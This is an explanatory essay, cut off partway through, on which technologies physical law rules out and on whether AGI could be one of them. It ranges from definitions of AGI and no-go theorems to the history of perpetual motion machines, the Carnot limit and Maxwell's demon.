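# Technologies Ruled Out by Physical Law, and Whether Artificial General Intelligence Is One of Them

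## What it means for a law of nature to rule out a technology

A law of nature rules out a technology if no device of any design could achieve it without breaking that well-tested law. In 1900, nobody had built a perpetual motion machine (one that runs forever and does useful work without fuel), turned lead or another base metal into gold, or flown in a powered aeroplane. People had long failed at all three, and those failures alone did not show which goals were impossible. Only perpetual motion was ruled out by law. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and physicists later made gold from other elements in nuclear reactions, though in minute amounts and at enormous expense.

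People now disagree in much the same way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Some say it will never exist, but they can mean several things by that, some of which have little to do with the laws of nature.

### Kinds of impossibility

A goal is logically impossible if reaching it would involve a contradiction. One example is cutting a 60-degree angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass. Geometers tried for about two thousand years, until a proof in 1837 showed that it can't be done. The cosmologist John Barrow points out in *Gödel and Physics* that people had long thought things impossible because nobody had managed them, whereas results like this one were proofs. The 1837 proof applies only to an unmarked straightedge, and trisection becomes easy if the straightedge has two marks on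 it.

Something is physically impossible when its description is coherent but a law of nature rules it out. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) takes her basic example from special relativity, in which no particle with mass can travel faster than light. A universe with faster particles would involve no contradiction, but relativity would not describe it.

A goal is practically infeasible when the means of achieving it are out of reach. According to Hossenfelder, physicists could test how gravity behaves at the quantum scale with a particle collider the size of the Milky Way, but nobody is going to build one. She distinguishes such goals from those that are out of reach for now because some knowledge is missing, as was roughly the case for the aeroplane in 1900.

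Some technologies will never exist because laws of nature exclude them. Others are physically possible but will never be built because they cost too much, nobody wants them enough, governments ban them, or civilisation collapses first. The evidence in the two cases is very different. A physicist can give a strong argument that no perpetual motion machine will be running in the year 5000, but anyone predicting that a physically possible machine will never be built can only guess what people will want and be able to afford.

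### What counts as AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) develops the human-matching idea by defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score gives equal weight to ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and vision. The definition excludes physical skills and doesn't require the combined expertise of all educated people, so a machine need not have the expertise of a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a violin maker all at once.

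Solving every possible problem is a far more ambitious goal, and there is a proof against it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) invokes the "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other, so a method can outperform others only by suiting the problems it actually meets. The paper concludes that an intelligence good at anything computable is not feasible. It adds that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen is the best chess player humanity has produced, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him.

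Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had already had this argument in public. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis holds that the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time and memory and handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

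This dispute matters less to the question of whether AGI can exist than its intensity suggests. Human brains are also subject to the no-free-lunch theorem, so the theorem can't by itself stop a machine from matching them. Goldfeder and colleagues mostly object that definitions based on human ability misuse the word "general" or set too narrow a target.

A more awkward objection is that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on which tasks should count. This makes it hard to say when AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI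 Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

But the vagueness of the definition doesn't much help the argument that AGI is impossible. Anyone arguing this must identify a cognitive task that people can do and no machine ever could, and the argument must hold for any reasonable choice of which people and which tasks count.

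### How a law excludes a machine

In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) compares two explanations of why a wheel meant to spin forever and drive a mill won't work. One is that a certain axle exerts too little torque on the wheel. The other is that the machine would violate a conservation law. Both are true, but only the second explains why fitting a better axle wouldn't help.

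A conservation law fixes the total of some quantity. Energy can move around and change form, but the total stays the same whatever machinery sits between input and output. A critic of a perpetual motion machine can therefore ignore the axle, the magnets and the hidden weights, draw a boundary around the machine and its energy sources, and compare the totals at the start and end. The boundary has to include the energy sources because a device plugged into the wall does not count as perpetual motion. Other laws constrain the order in which things can happen. Heat does not pass from a cold body to a hot one unless something else changes as well, and in relativity no signal arrives before light crossing empty space would. A critic can apply these laws too by looking only at the start and end of the process.

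Sometimes a law sets a minimum requirement for reaching a goal without ruling out the goal itself. Deutsch considers turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a mass *M* of gold. Relativity rules this out for any machine supplied with less energy than (*M* − *m*)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light, but permits it above that amount.

Even simple exclusions have premises that are easy to miss. Deutsch notes that conservation of energy, as physicists usually state it, does not quite rule out perpetual motion. A machine could supply energy forever if its own energy could become ever more negative. Ruling out such a machine also requires that energy have a lower bound.

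### No-go theorems

A no-go theorem is a formal proof that a result is impossible if certain stated assumptions hold. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of such proofs in quantum physics, describes them as showing that the assumptions cannot all be true together with the theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be given up. In general, if assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ jointly imply that goal *G* is unreachable, then reaching *G* would show that at least one of those assumptions is false.

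Other people can check a proof's derivation line by line, so errors in it tend to be found. The assumptions are harder to check. The chance that all of them are true is at most the chance that the least likely one is true, and usually lower. Five independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely, have a 59 percent chance of all being true. If any assumption is false, the goal might still be unreachable for some other reason, but the proof gives little reason to think so.

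Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, calls it "rather trivial" that a questionable assumption makes the whole proof dubious, but he thinks quantum physicists need the reminder, and their history supports him. Quantum mechanics mostly predicts probabilities, and some physicists hoped to complete it with hidden variables, extra quantities that would settle each outcome in advance. Early no-go theorems supposedly showed that no such completion could exist. John Bell, in the paper that contains his own famous theorem, first explained why those earlier proofs had not shown this, as Laudisa recounts in *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013). Bohmian mechanics, in which particles follow definite paths, was a working counterexample. Bell's theorem rules out less than the early ones were supposed to. It excludes *local* hidden variables,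 the sort in which nothing done in one place instantly affects what happens somewhere else.

Assumptions can also be loosened on purpose. Arrow's theorem in economics shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Economists who treated those conditions as adjustable found new ways to reach the original goal, according to *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023). Whether this approach helps depends on the assumption. A perpetual motion machine would require loosening the conservation of energy, which an inventor can't do the way a voting theorist can relax a fairness condition.

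### Where the boundary lies

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch says that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge".

He argues by elimination. If something blocks a goal that no law of nature forbids, people may simply lack the knowledge or wealth to achieve it, which is a local shortage that no law makes permanent. The other possibility is that the obstacle would remain no matter what anyone learned. But then the statement that it always remains would itself express a law of nature, which contradicts the assumption that no law forbids the goal.

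A galaxy-sized collider might require only knowledge and wealth, but more wealth than any civilisation will ever have. Deutsch can still call building it possible, since he counts a task as possible even if nobody ever performs it. In the book, he also applies his division to transformations performed "in a given time with given resources". Building the collider by 2100 with the output of one planet is therefore a separate task, and physics may well forbid it. The division is therefore consistent, but it doesn't tell a forecaster whether the collider will ever exist, which depends on what resources people will have and how they choose to use them.

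He is more convincing about what an impossibility argument must contain. A valid one, he writes, must ultimately rest on some law of nature. Past disputes over aeroplanes and nuclear power rested mostly on the participants' intuitions instead. He places a burden on optimists too, because anyone who says an unbuilt thing is possible is relying on some general principle, stated or not.

The physicist Michio Kaku uses a different classification in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), which combines whether a technology violates physical law with how long it might take to arrive. Skeptic magazine lists his three classes. Class I technologies, such as force fields, starships and robots, are impossible today but within known physics, and Kaku expects them within a century or two. Class II technologies, which include faster-than-light travel and time travel, lie at the edge of what physicists understand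 and might take millennia or millions of years. Class III technologies violate known physical laws, and Kaku includes only perpetual motion and precognition.

It is hard to see what evidence could support a date a million years away. Kaku's placement of faster-than-light travel is also odd, because Hossenfelder uses exceeding the speed of light as her standard example of something the laws do not allow. Both can be right only if the light-speed limit rests on assumptions that some kind of ship could get around. Kaku does not completely rule out even Class III. In a passage quoted in a Los Angeles Times (2008) review, he writes that if its members turned out to be possible, it would mean "a fundamental shift in our understanding of physics".

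Hossenfelder goes further and argues that nobody can know for certain which limits are fundamental. A proof concerns mathematical objects. Applying it to the world takes a physical theory that links those objects to real things, and no amount of evidence can verify that the theory is true. So a no-go theorem cannot establish that nature forbids something. Arguments from practical impossibility have the same problem, since they use the same theories to calculate what is practical. A long run of failure shows only that nobody has succeeded yet. Physicists can therefore say only that something is impossible "to our best current knowledge".

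She is right about certainty, but her argument offers little hope for perpetual motion. It applies equally to every law in physics, so it cannot show that one limit is less secure than another. That depends on how well each law has held up in tests. In the 1920s, experiments on beta decay, a form of radioactivity, seemed to show energy disappearing. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an unknown particle was carrying it off. As Deutsch tells the story, the guess soon explained other observations too, while no good explanation without energy conservation turned up. A law that has survived such a challenge deserves far more trust than a theorem whose assumptions nobody has tested.

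### Four questions

Four questions help distinguish a goal that a law of nature rules out from one that is only hard to reach. The answers are not the same for perpetual motion, faster-than-light travel, gold-making and AGI.

1. Which law forbids it? "Nobody has managed it" and "it is too complicated" do not name one.
2. Does the law forbid the goal, or only a design? The proof of 1837 forbids trisection with an unmarked straightedge, and leaves other tools alone.
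3. On what assumptions does the prohibition rest, and how well have people tested them?
4. Does nature contain an example? Whatever exists is permitted, so an example settles the matter of law, though it leaves open whether people can copy it at a price they would pay. Birds settled it for flight. For AGI the proposed example is the human brain.

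## Machines that put out more energy than they take in

A perpetual motion machine of the first kind would put out more energy than it takes in. Conservation of energy rules this out, and physicists doubt this impossibility less than almost any other. A machine of the second kind would conserve energy but run on heat from a single source at one temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Mathematicians and engineers were already rejecting machines of the first kind about two and a half centuries before anyone stated the law of conservation of energy, which shows that a claim of impossibility can be strong without a law to support it.

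### The overbalanced wheel

In the 12th century the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II proposed fixing weights to the rim of a wheel so that its turning would shift them and keep it permanently unbalanced. The idea reached Europe through an Arabic treatise, according to *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (Jenkins, 2013). Around 1640 the Marquess of Worcester designed a wheel whose weights always hang further from the axle on the right than on the left. He claimed to have shown one to Charles I, but never explicitly said that it had worked.

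A weight's turning effect, or torque, is its pull multiplied by its horizontal distance from the axle, so weights further out on the right should produce more torque than those on the left. Suppose a 1-kilogram weight, which gravity pulls with about 10 newtons, goes down the right side at 0.5 metres from the axle and up the left side at 0.3 metres. Torque added up over the angle turned gives energy, which for a weight equals the pull times the drop. On the right, the weight drops a full metre and gives the wheel 10 joules. On the left, it climbs 0.6 metres, which takes 6 joules. The wheel seems to gain 4 joules per turn.

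But the weight also has to change its distance from the axle. At the bottom, something must pull it in from 0.5 to 0.3 metres, which lifts it 0.2 metres and takes 2 joules. At the top, something must push it back out by the same amount, which lifts it again and takes another 2 joules. These 4 joules use up the whole gain.

An inventor will want the weight to shift by itself, say by sliding in a slot along a spoke. It slides outwards only when the spoke dips below the horizontal, at three o'clock, and inwards only when the spoke rises above the horizontal, at nine o'clock. On the right, the weight travels the upper quarter at 0.3 metres from the hub and the lower quarter at 0.5, which gives the wheel 3 + 5 = 8 joules. On the left, it travels the lower quarter at 0.5 metres and the upper quarter at 0.3, which uses 5 + 3 = 8 joules. The torques cancel over the full turn, and friction stops the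 wheel. Hinged arms or slanted slots change where the weight shifts but not the net energy, because the weight ends each turn at the height where it started.

John Desaguliers, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, gave essentially this argument in 1721. A device driven only by gravity must keep lowering its centre of mass to keep turning against friction, and a wheel that returns to its starting position can't do that. In 1719 he had demonstrated a jointed balance, described in Today in Science History's *The inventors' paradox*, on which one weight balances another wherever it sits on the cross-arm. This works because a weight's distance from the centre gives no advantage unless it changes how far the weight falls.

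### Stevin's chain

The Flemish mathematician and engineer Simon Stevin already used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise in the late 16th century. He imagined a wedge on a level base, with one slope twice as long as the other, and an endless chain of equal, evenly spaced balls draped over it. Four balls rest on the long slope, two rest on the short one, and the others hang in a loop underneath.

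If the chain started to slide, each ball would move into the place of the next and the arrangement would be exactly as before, so the same imbalance would keep it sliding forever. Stevin thought this absurd and concluded that the chain stays still. The loop underneath hangs symmetrically and pulls equally on both sides, so he could remove it without upsetting the balance. Four balls on the long slope therefore balance two on the short one. More generally, the force needed to hold a weight on a smooth slope is the weight multiplied by the slope's height and divided by its length.

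Stevin's argument has to exclude a chain that starts from rest by itself and keeps gaining speed. A frictionless chain that somebody had pushed could coast forever, but it would produce no energy.

The rule he derived is correct, as Jenkins notes, and anyone can check it with a plank and a spring balance. Its correctness supported the premise better than a list of failed wheels could. Galileo later used similar reasoning to show that the speed of a body sliding without friction depends only on how far it has descended.

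### Orffyreus and the limits of mechanics

In the 1710s Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, exhibited wheels that he said gravity alone kept turning. The one he built at Kassel in Germany was 12 feet across. The local ruler had it sealed in a room for several weeks, and it was turning rapidly when the room was opened. The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Leibniz recommended the invention to the Russian tsar's physician. In 1727 Orffyreus's maid ran away and revealed that members of the household had been turning the wheels from an adjacent room.

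One of his defenders, the Leiden professor Willem 's Gravesande, had a theoretical reason to think such a machine possible. Physicists disagreed about whether the "force" of a moving body was proportional to its speed or to its speed squared. A body that falls 4 feet lands only twice as fast as one that falls 1 foot. If speed is the right measure, lifting a weight 4 feet takes 2 units of force, while letting it fall 1 foot four times, with a stop after each fall, yields 4. The machine would gain 2 units every cycle.

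'S Gravesande then dropped weights into wax and soft clay and measured the dents. The results convinced him that the force grows in proportion to the height of the fall, and so to the square of the speed. Four 1-foot falls therefore produce exactly as much force as a 4-foot lift requires, and in 1722 he withdrew his argument. Until then, even the case against a machine driven by gravity alone had depended on a fact that competent people disputed.

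He still believed in Orffyreus. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli had suggested to him that the wheel was a "mixed" perpetual motion, in which some other active principle assisted gravity. Bernoulli thought that natural processes such as fermentation could do this. The suggestion was reasonable given the physics of 1722, because mechanics dealt with weights, levers and collisions, and nobody had a law that also covered heat, chemistry and magnets.

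### The Paris refusal of 1775

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining proposals for perpetual motion, angle trisection and squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a straightedge and compass (Jacob 2005, *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*). The decision was prompted by a paper from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who had calculated that π equals 256/81 using his own definition of the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the circle since 1686.

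The Academy published four reasons, which Jacob quotes as they applied to squaring the circle. Proofs by James Gregory and Isaac Newton about a related problem suggested that the construction was impossible. The Academy had learned over seventy years that refuting authors did no good. According to a popular rumour, governments had promised large rewards for a solution. The obsession had also ruined families. Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated the harm, since only about ten of the roughly 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably.

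Only the first of these is a reason to think the goal impossible. The others are reasons not to spend time on it, and they apply equally to perpetual motion, which also had a rumoured prize. Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* reported that in 1852 an American consul wrote to ask about the Academy's prize for perpetual motion, and the Academy replied that it had never offered one and did not consider communications on the subject.

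The Academy could rely on good mechanics to judge machines built from wheels and weights, but for anything involving heat or magnetism it had little beyond a long record of failure and a general conviction that nothing comes from nothing. *Perpetual Movement*, an early Encyclopaedia Britannica entry, states the case with about the right strength, claiming only that mechanics gives people "reason to think" the goal can't be reached. That was enough to justify not spending time on the papers, since there were many of them and each was unlikely to be right.

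Later work supported the Academy on all three problems. Proofs in 1837 and 1882 showed that compass and straightedge cannot trisect every angle or square the circle, and between those dates physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion. But long failure alone was weak evidence that something was impossible, since people first flew, in a Montgolfier balloon, eight years after the Academy's refusal.

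### Conservation of energy

In the 1840s Robert Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz extended the conservation law from mechanics to the rest of physics. Joule let falling weights drive a paddle in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed. By 1850 he had settled on 772 foot-pounds as the work needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, and his experiments with electric currents and compressed air had given roughly similar figures. Helmholtz argued in 1847 that mechanical, thermal, electrical, magnetic and chemical processes all exchange one conserved quantity, which physicists now call energy. This closed Bernoulli's loophole, because any active principle that drives a wheel is an energy source, and the wheel's builder has to count it as an input.

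Using thermodynamics to rule out perpetual motion may seem circular because, according to Invention & Technology's *The Perpetual Search For Perpetual Motion*, the laws of thermodynamics rested on the unprovable axiom that perpetual motion is impossible. Jacob Wainwright, an American civil engineer, complained that thermodynamics was "based upon nothing more substantial than faith and a bald supposition". He had a point about the order of the reasoning, since Helmholtz started from the impossibility of perpetual motion.

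But the premise had measurable consequences. If one way of turning work into heat gave a better rate than another, an inventor could convert work to heat by the better route, convert it back by the other and keep the extra energy. Physicists have measured these rates with increasing precision since Joule and have found no difference.

The law also makes mistakes easier to find. In 1917 Garabed Giragossian promised the United States unlimited free energy, and the House of Representatives voted 234 to 14 to investigate. A motor of a twentieth of a horsepower kept his machine, a flywheel, spinning, but stopping it took ten horsepower, and he hoped to extract the difference. But horsepower measures the rate at which energy flows. A twentieth of a horsepower for 200 seconds delivers the same energy as ten horsepower for one second, so the wheel was only releasing energy that the motor had slowly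 stored in it.

### Why energy is conserved

In 1915 the mathematician Emmy Noether found a deeper reason for conservation laws. Her theorem connects each of them to a symmetry, a change that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. For energy, the symmetry is a shift in time, so energy is conserved if the laws do not change from one moment to another.

If gravity were a tenth weaker every night, an inventor could lift a 1-kilogram weight one metre at night using about 9 joules, get back about 10 by lowering it in the daytime, and repeat this forever.

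The theorem's second condition is that the laws must follow from an action, a single quantity from which physicists derive all the equations of motion. Newton's laws of motion don't guarantee this by themselves. They allow forces for which the work done between two places depends on the route, and a round trip under such a force could yield a net gain of energy. As Jenkins notes, the astronomer George Airy stressed this gap in his 1830 paper *On certain Conditions under which a Perpetual Motion is possible*.

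The modern prohibition therefore depends on these two assumptions, but both are very well supported. Physicists' theories of the known fundamental forces all have an action. Light that left distant galaxies billions of years ago shows the same atomic patterns as light from gas in a laboratory, once astronomers correct for the stretching of its waves. Nobody has found a natural process that produces energy from nothing.

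The stretching of those waves raises a difficulty because Noether's theorem gives a conserved total only if the background stays the same over time, and the universe as a whole is expanding. Its oldest light has stretched about 1,100-fold since it was released, so each photon has lost more than 99.9 percent of its energy without passing it to anything obvious. Some cosmologists say that energy is not conserved on this scale. Others assign energy to the gravitational field to make the total balance, but they have no single definition of that energy that works for every kind of universe.

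The expansion of the universe doesn't make such a machine possible, because general relativity still requires energy to balance locally. In any region small enough for the curvature of spacetime not to matter, such as a workshop, the energy inside changes only when energy crosses the boundary. A workshop also doesn't expand with the universe, since ordinary forces hold it together. Even if it expanded at the full cosmic rate, it would grow by only about 7 parts in 100 billion a year, and the stretching takes energy out of light. A cable between two receding galaxies might in principle turn a winch, but it would have to be millions of light-years long and would draw on something outside the machine.

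### Joseph Newman's machine

In August 1980 Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a US patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". In *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the device as a heavy rotating magnet with a very long coil of copper wire. A battery pack supplied current to the coil through a rotating switch. Newman said the device converted some of its own matter into energy by releasing "gyroscopic" particles, in accordance with Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*².

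Mass counts as energy in relativity, so a machine that consumed its own copper would be using fuel, as a nuclear reactor does, and would not violate any conservation law. Producing an extra 5 watts for a year would consume only about 2 millionths of a gram of copper. The question was whether Newman's machine converted copper into energy.

In 1982, the Patent Office's Board of Appeals set out who bears the burden of proof when an invention contradicts known scientific principles. The examiner need only point out the contradiction. The applicant must then show either that the invention doesn't violate the principles or that they are wrong. Newman had tried to show that his invention didn't violate them, but the board found no evidence that it converted mass into energy.

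Newman sued, and the court appointed William Schuyler, a former Commissioner of Patents, to evaluate the evidence. Schuyler had reports of tests at universities and elsewhere in which the machine apparently put out more electrical energy than its batteries put in. The Patent Office had an affidavit calling this result "impossible", but no measurements. Schuyler called Newman's evidence "overwhelming" and recommended a patent, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989). The Patent Office objected, and the district court eventually ordered Newman to hand over a machine for testing at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory. The appeals court stopped the Bureau from dismantling it. The court also noted that some Bureau employees had criticised the machine before anyone there had tested it, according to *In Re Newman*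 (Kramer, 1988).

*Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) describes tests run from March to June 1986. The researchers used two instruments to measure the input, which was the power leaving a pack of nine-volt batteries. They used three methods to measure the output, which was the power reaching a resistor connected across the device's coil. In 77 recorded measurements, the output was between 27 and 77 percent of the input. The highest figure came from a method that always read too high, and the corrected value was 67 percent, give or take 6.

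Instrument error probably explains much of the gain that other people had measured. The current came in sharp pulses, with peaks up to about ten times the effective average, and Hebner and colleagues warn that many instruments respond wrongly to such signals. Nobody retested the earlier set-ups to check.

At the trial, Newman's lawyer complained that the Bureau had grounded the machine and filtered out the high-frequency spikes in its current, although Newman's wiring diagrams show neither grounds nor filters. Roger Hastings, a physicist and one of Newman's witnesses, thought these spikes might be recharging the batteries. The witnesses had seen apparently exhausted batteries run a Newman motor for hours and then drive an ordinary motor again.

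The complaint is partly justified, because the Bureau never measured battery life. But it had checked the filter and found that the power above 8,000 cycles per second was less than 3 percent of the power below. Leaving that power out made the input look smaller, and the machine slightly more efficient, than it was. The Bureau also checked the direction of power flow and found that, on balance, the batteries were supplying the machine. As for the grounding, Newman himself had connected the machine to a grounded wall outlet when he set it up at the laboratory.

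The district court accepted the tests in full and held that the Bureau "had no reason to measure anything else". Newman had refused to say where the output should be measured and had not objected to the published test plan. He had insisted on the right to have observers present, but sent none. The judge inferred that Newman had known the results would go against him, and called his later criticisms "specious". The appeals court upheld the decision in July 1989.

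### Patents today

The United States granted about eleven patents for perpetual motion machines before Congress reformed the patent system in 1836, according to Invention & Technology. The Patent Office began requiring a model with such applications in 1891, stopped considering them in 1918, and burned those still on file in 1930.

Current practice is less absolute. The patentability chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, *MPEP 2100*, includes guidelines on the legal requirement that an invention be useful. Examiners can reject a machine that can't work as claimed, because it isn't useful. The standard for rejection is strict. The invention must be "totally incapable of achieving a useful result", as BlueIron IP's *How does the USPTO handle "incredible" or "wholly inoperative" inventions?* quotes it. The manual lists perpetual motion among its examples. Applicants generally don't have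 to supply a model, but the manual makes perpetual motion the exception.

In practice, the patent office will not examine the claims until the inventor produces a working prototype, according to IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011). The application can proceed if thorough testing shows that the prototype puts out more energy than it takes in.

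## Engines that run on the heat of their surroundings

A ship that ran on nothing but the warmth of the sea would be a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. A cubic metre of sea water releases about 4 million joules when it cools by one degree, about as much energy as a tenth of a litre of diesel. The ship would leave slightly colder water behind it, and friction against the hull would turn the engine's work back into heat. Energy would be conserved at every stage, so only the second law of thermodynamics rules out such a ship.

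### The Carnot limit

The Kelvin-Planck form of the second law of thermodynamics forbids any process whose only result is to take heat from a source at one temperature and turn it into work. A process can turn heat entirely into work if it also changes something else. For example, gas in a cylinder can expand slowly against a piston, drawing heat from the room and turning all of it into work. But the gas ends up spread out, and compressing it again at the same temperature takes at least as much work as it produced. To produce net work over a full cycle, an engine has to compress the gas while it is colder, so it needs somewhere colder than the room to release some of the heat.

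In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the most work an engine can get this way. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) derives his limit from entropy. When a body at absolute temperature *T* takes in heat *Q*, its entropy rises by *Q*/*T*, and when it gives up that heat, its entropy falls by the same amount. Under the second law, total entropy can never fall.

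Suppose an engine takes heat *Q*₁ from a hot source at temperature *T*₁ and releases heat *Q*₂ into a cold one at *T*₂. Conservation of energy makes the work *W* equal to *Q*₁ − *Q*₂. The engine returns to its starting state after each cycle, so its own entropy doesn't change. The cold source must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the hot source loses, which means that *Q*₂/*T*₂ ≥ *Q*₁/*T*₁. It follows that

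*W*/*Q*₁ ≤ 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁.

If sea water is 298 kelvin (25 °C) at the surface and 278 kelvin (5 °C) in the depths, an engine running between the two can turn at most 1 − 278/298, or about 6.7 percent, of the heat it takes from the surface into work. For every 1,000 joules of heat, it can do at most 67 joules of work and has to release at least 933 joules into the cold water. If both temperatures are the same, the limit is zero. No choice of fluid or mechanism can change the limit, because its derivation uses only the two temperatures.

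### The zeromotor

John Gamgee, a British veterinarian who had built the first mechanically frozen ice rink, thought he could do without the cold source. He patented his engine, known as the zeromotor, in April 1881. It used ammonia, which boils at about −33 °C at atmospheric pressure, so river or sea water is warm enough to boil it. At 20 °C, ammonia vapour has a pressure of more than eight atmospheres.

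According to the patent, the vapour would expand in a small cylinder and then in a larger one, pushing a piston in each and cooling. Gamgee expected it to lose so much heat that nearly all of it would come out as liquid, so the engine would need no separate condenser. An insulated vessel would collect the liquid, and a pump and an injector would force it back into the boiler.

According to Hibbert's *The second law violators*, the US Navy was interested in the motor because it was expanding its fleet and did not know where it would find enough coal. The Secretary of the Navy and President Garfield both inspected the motor. Benjamin Isherwood, the Navy's chief engineer during the Civil War, who had written a standard textbook on steam engineering, urged the department to take it seriously. *Invention & Technology* quotes him on its importance "to the Navy and to mankind at large".

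The engine fails at the condensing step. When ammonia vapour expands from 20 °C down to atmospheric pressure, even a perfect engine turns only about 13 percent of it to liquid. The rest is still vapour, at −33 °C. To condense, it must give up more heat, but heat flows unaided only into something colder, and no river is colder than −33 °C. Gamgee's insulation could not remove the heat still in the vapour, because insulation only keeps outside heat from entering the vessel.

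A refrigerator could remove the heat, but Hibbert points out that this would take more energy than the piston stroke had supplied. A compressor could instead squeeze the vapour until it condensed at the river's temperature, but this would take at least as much work as the expansion gave. The second law allows an ammonia engine that uses cold deep water to condense its vapour, within the 6.7 percent efficiency limit, and rules out only the version without the cold water.

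Isherwood knew more about steam than almost anyone in the country, and physicists had stated the second law about thirty years earlier. His mistake was easier to make than believing in an overbalanced wheel, because he could have checked the energy at every step of Gamgee's cycle and found it conserved.

### A law about averages

Heat is the random motion of molecules, and a small group of molecules will sometimes, by chance, move in a way that briefly lowers entropy. The second law as physicists understood it in the 1850s, that total entropy never falls, was therefore too strong. Whitney (2023), in *Illusory Cracks in the Second Law of Thermodynamics in Quantum Nanoelectronics*, uses a weaker version, in which entropy cannot fall when averaged over all the random fluctuations.

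A result from the late 20th century, the steady-state fluctuation theorem, shows how rare the exceptions are. It measures entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant *k*, which is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Under certain conditions, the probability *P* of a fall of *s* units is related to the probability of an equal rise by

*P*(−*s*) = *P*(*s*) × e⁻ˢ.

A fall in entropy of 1 unit (Boltzmann's constant) is 37 percent as likely as a rise of 1 unit. A fall of 10 units is about 1/22,000 as likely as a rise of 10 units. Turning one joule of heat at 300 kelvin into work would lower entropy by about 2.4 × 10²⁰ units, and writing out the odds against that would take about 10²⁰ digits.

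In 1912 the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski explained that no automatic device can keep producing usable work from the heat of its surroundings if it has nothing colder to work with. A speck of pollen in water may gain energy from the water for an instant, but a machine that relies on such gains will lose energy at other moments, and over many cycles its gains can't exceed its losses.

### Maxwell's demon

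An inventor might hope to keep the lucky fluctuations and block the unlucky ones. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described how this could work in a letter of 1867. Two vessels of gas, one hotter than the other, share a wall with a small hole in it. A tiny being watches the molecules and opens or closes a weightless shutter over the hole. It lets unusually slow molecules pass from the hot side to the cold side, and unusually fast ones pass from the cold side to the hot side. The hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas gets colder, though no one has done any work on either. An ordinary heat engine could then run on the temperature difference.

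Kelvin named Maxwell's imagined being a demon. Maxwell thought that people could not do what the demon does, "not being clever enough" (quoted in Kastner 2025, *Maxwell's Demon*), and he was not proposing to build a machine. If lack of skill were the only obstacle, the second law would describe only an engineering difficulty that a good enough builder could overcome.

A living demon would not break the second law. Whitney imagines sorting the molecules himself, one a second, and lowering the entropy of the gas by about 1 unit each time. A human body gives off about 100 watts of heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by about 2 × 10²² units a second. This example doesn't show that every possible demon must produce more entropy than it removes, so physicists had to study demons simple enough to analyse completely.

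### The trapdoor and the ratchet

Maxwell noticed that the demon hardly needed intelligence, since a one-way valve might do the same job. Smoluchowski later studied a light trapdoor, held shut by a weak spring, in a wall between two gases at the same temperature. Molecules from the left push the trapdoor open and pass through, while molecules from the right push it shut. Gas should therefore build up on the right, and the extra pressure could drive a turbine.

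The trapdoor has to be light enough for a single molecule to open. A door that light has thermal motion as violent as the molecules', so it keeps opening at random and letting molecules back through.

Whitney points out that this argument only makes it plausible that the trapdoor fails. Smoluchowski showed that the flapping would greatly reduce the flow to the right, but a perpetual motion machine needs only a small flow, so the second law holds only if the net flow is exactly zero. Whitney therefore analyses an electronic version, in which electrons replace the gas and the door has two states, open and closed. The door can't act as a demon unless something damps its thermal motion. The damping requires a colder body, whose entropy rises enough to satisfy the second law.

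The French physicist Louis Georges Gouy had proposed a different device in 1888. Molecules strike a pollen grain and make it twist back and forth at random. A fine wire connects the grain to a toothed wheel. A catch called a pawl lets the wheel turn in only one direction, so it should slowly wind up a weight.

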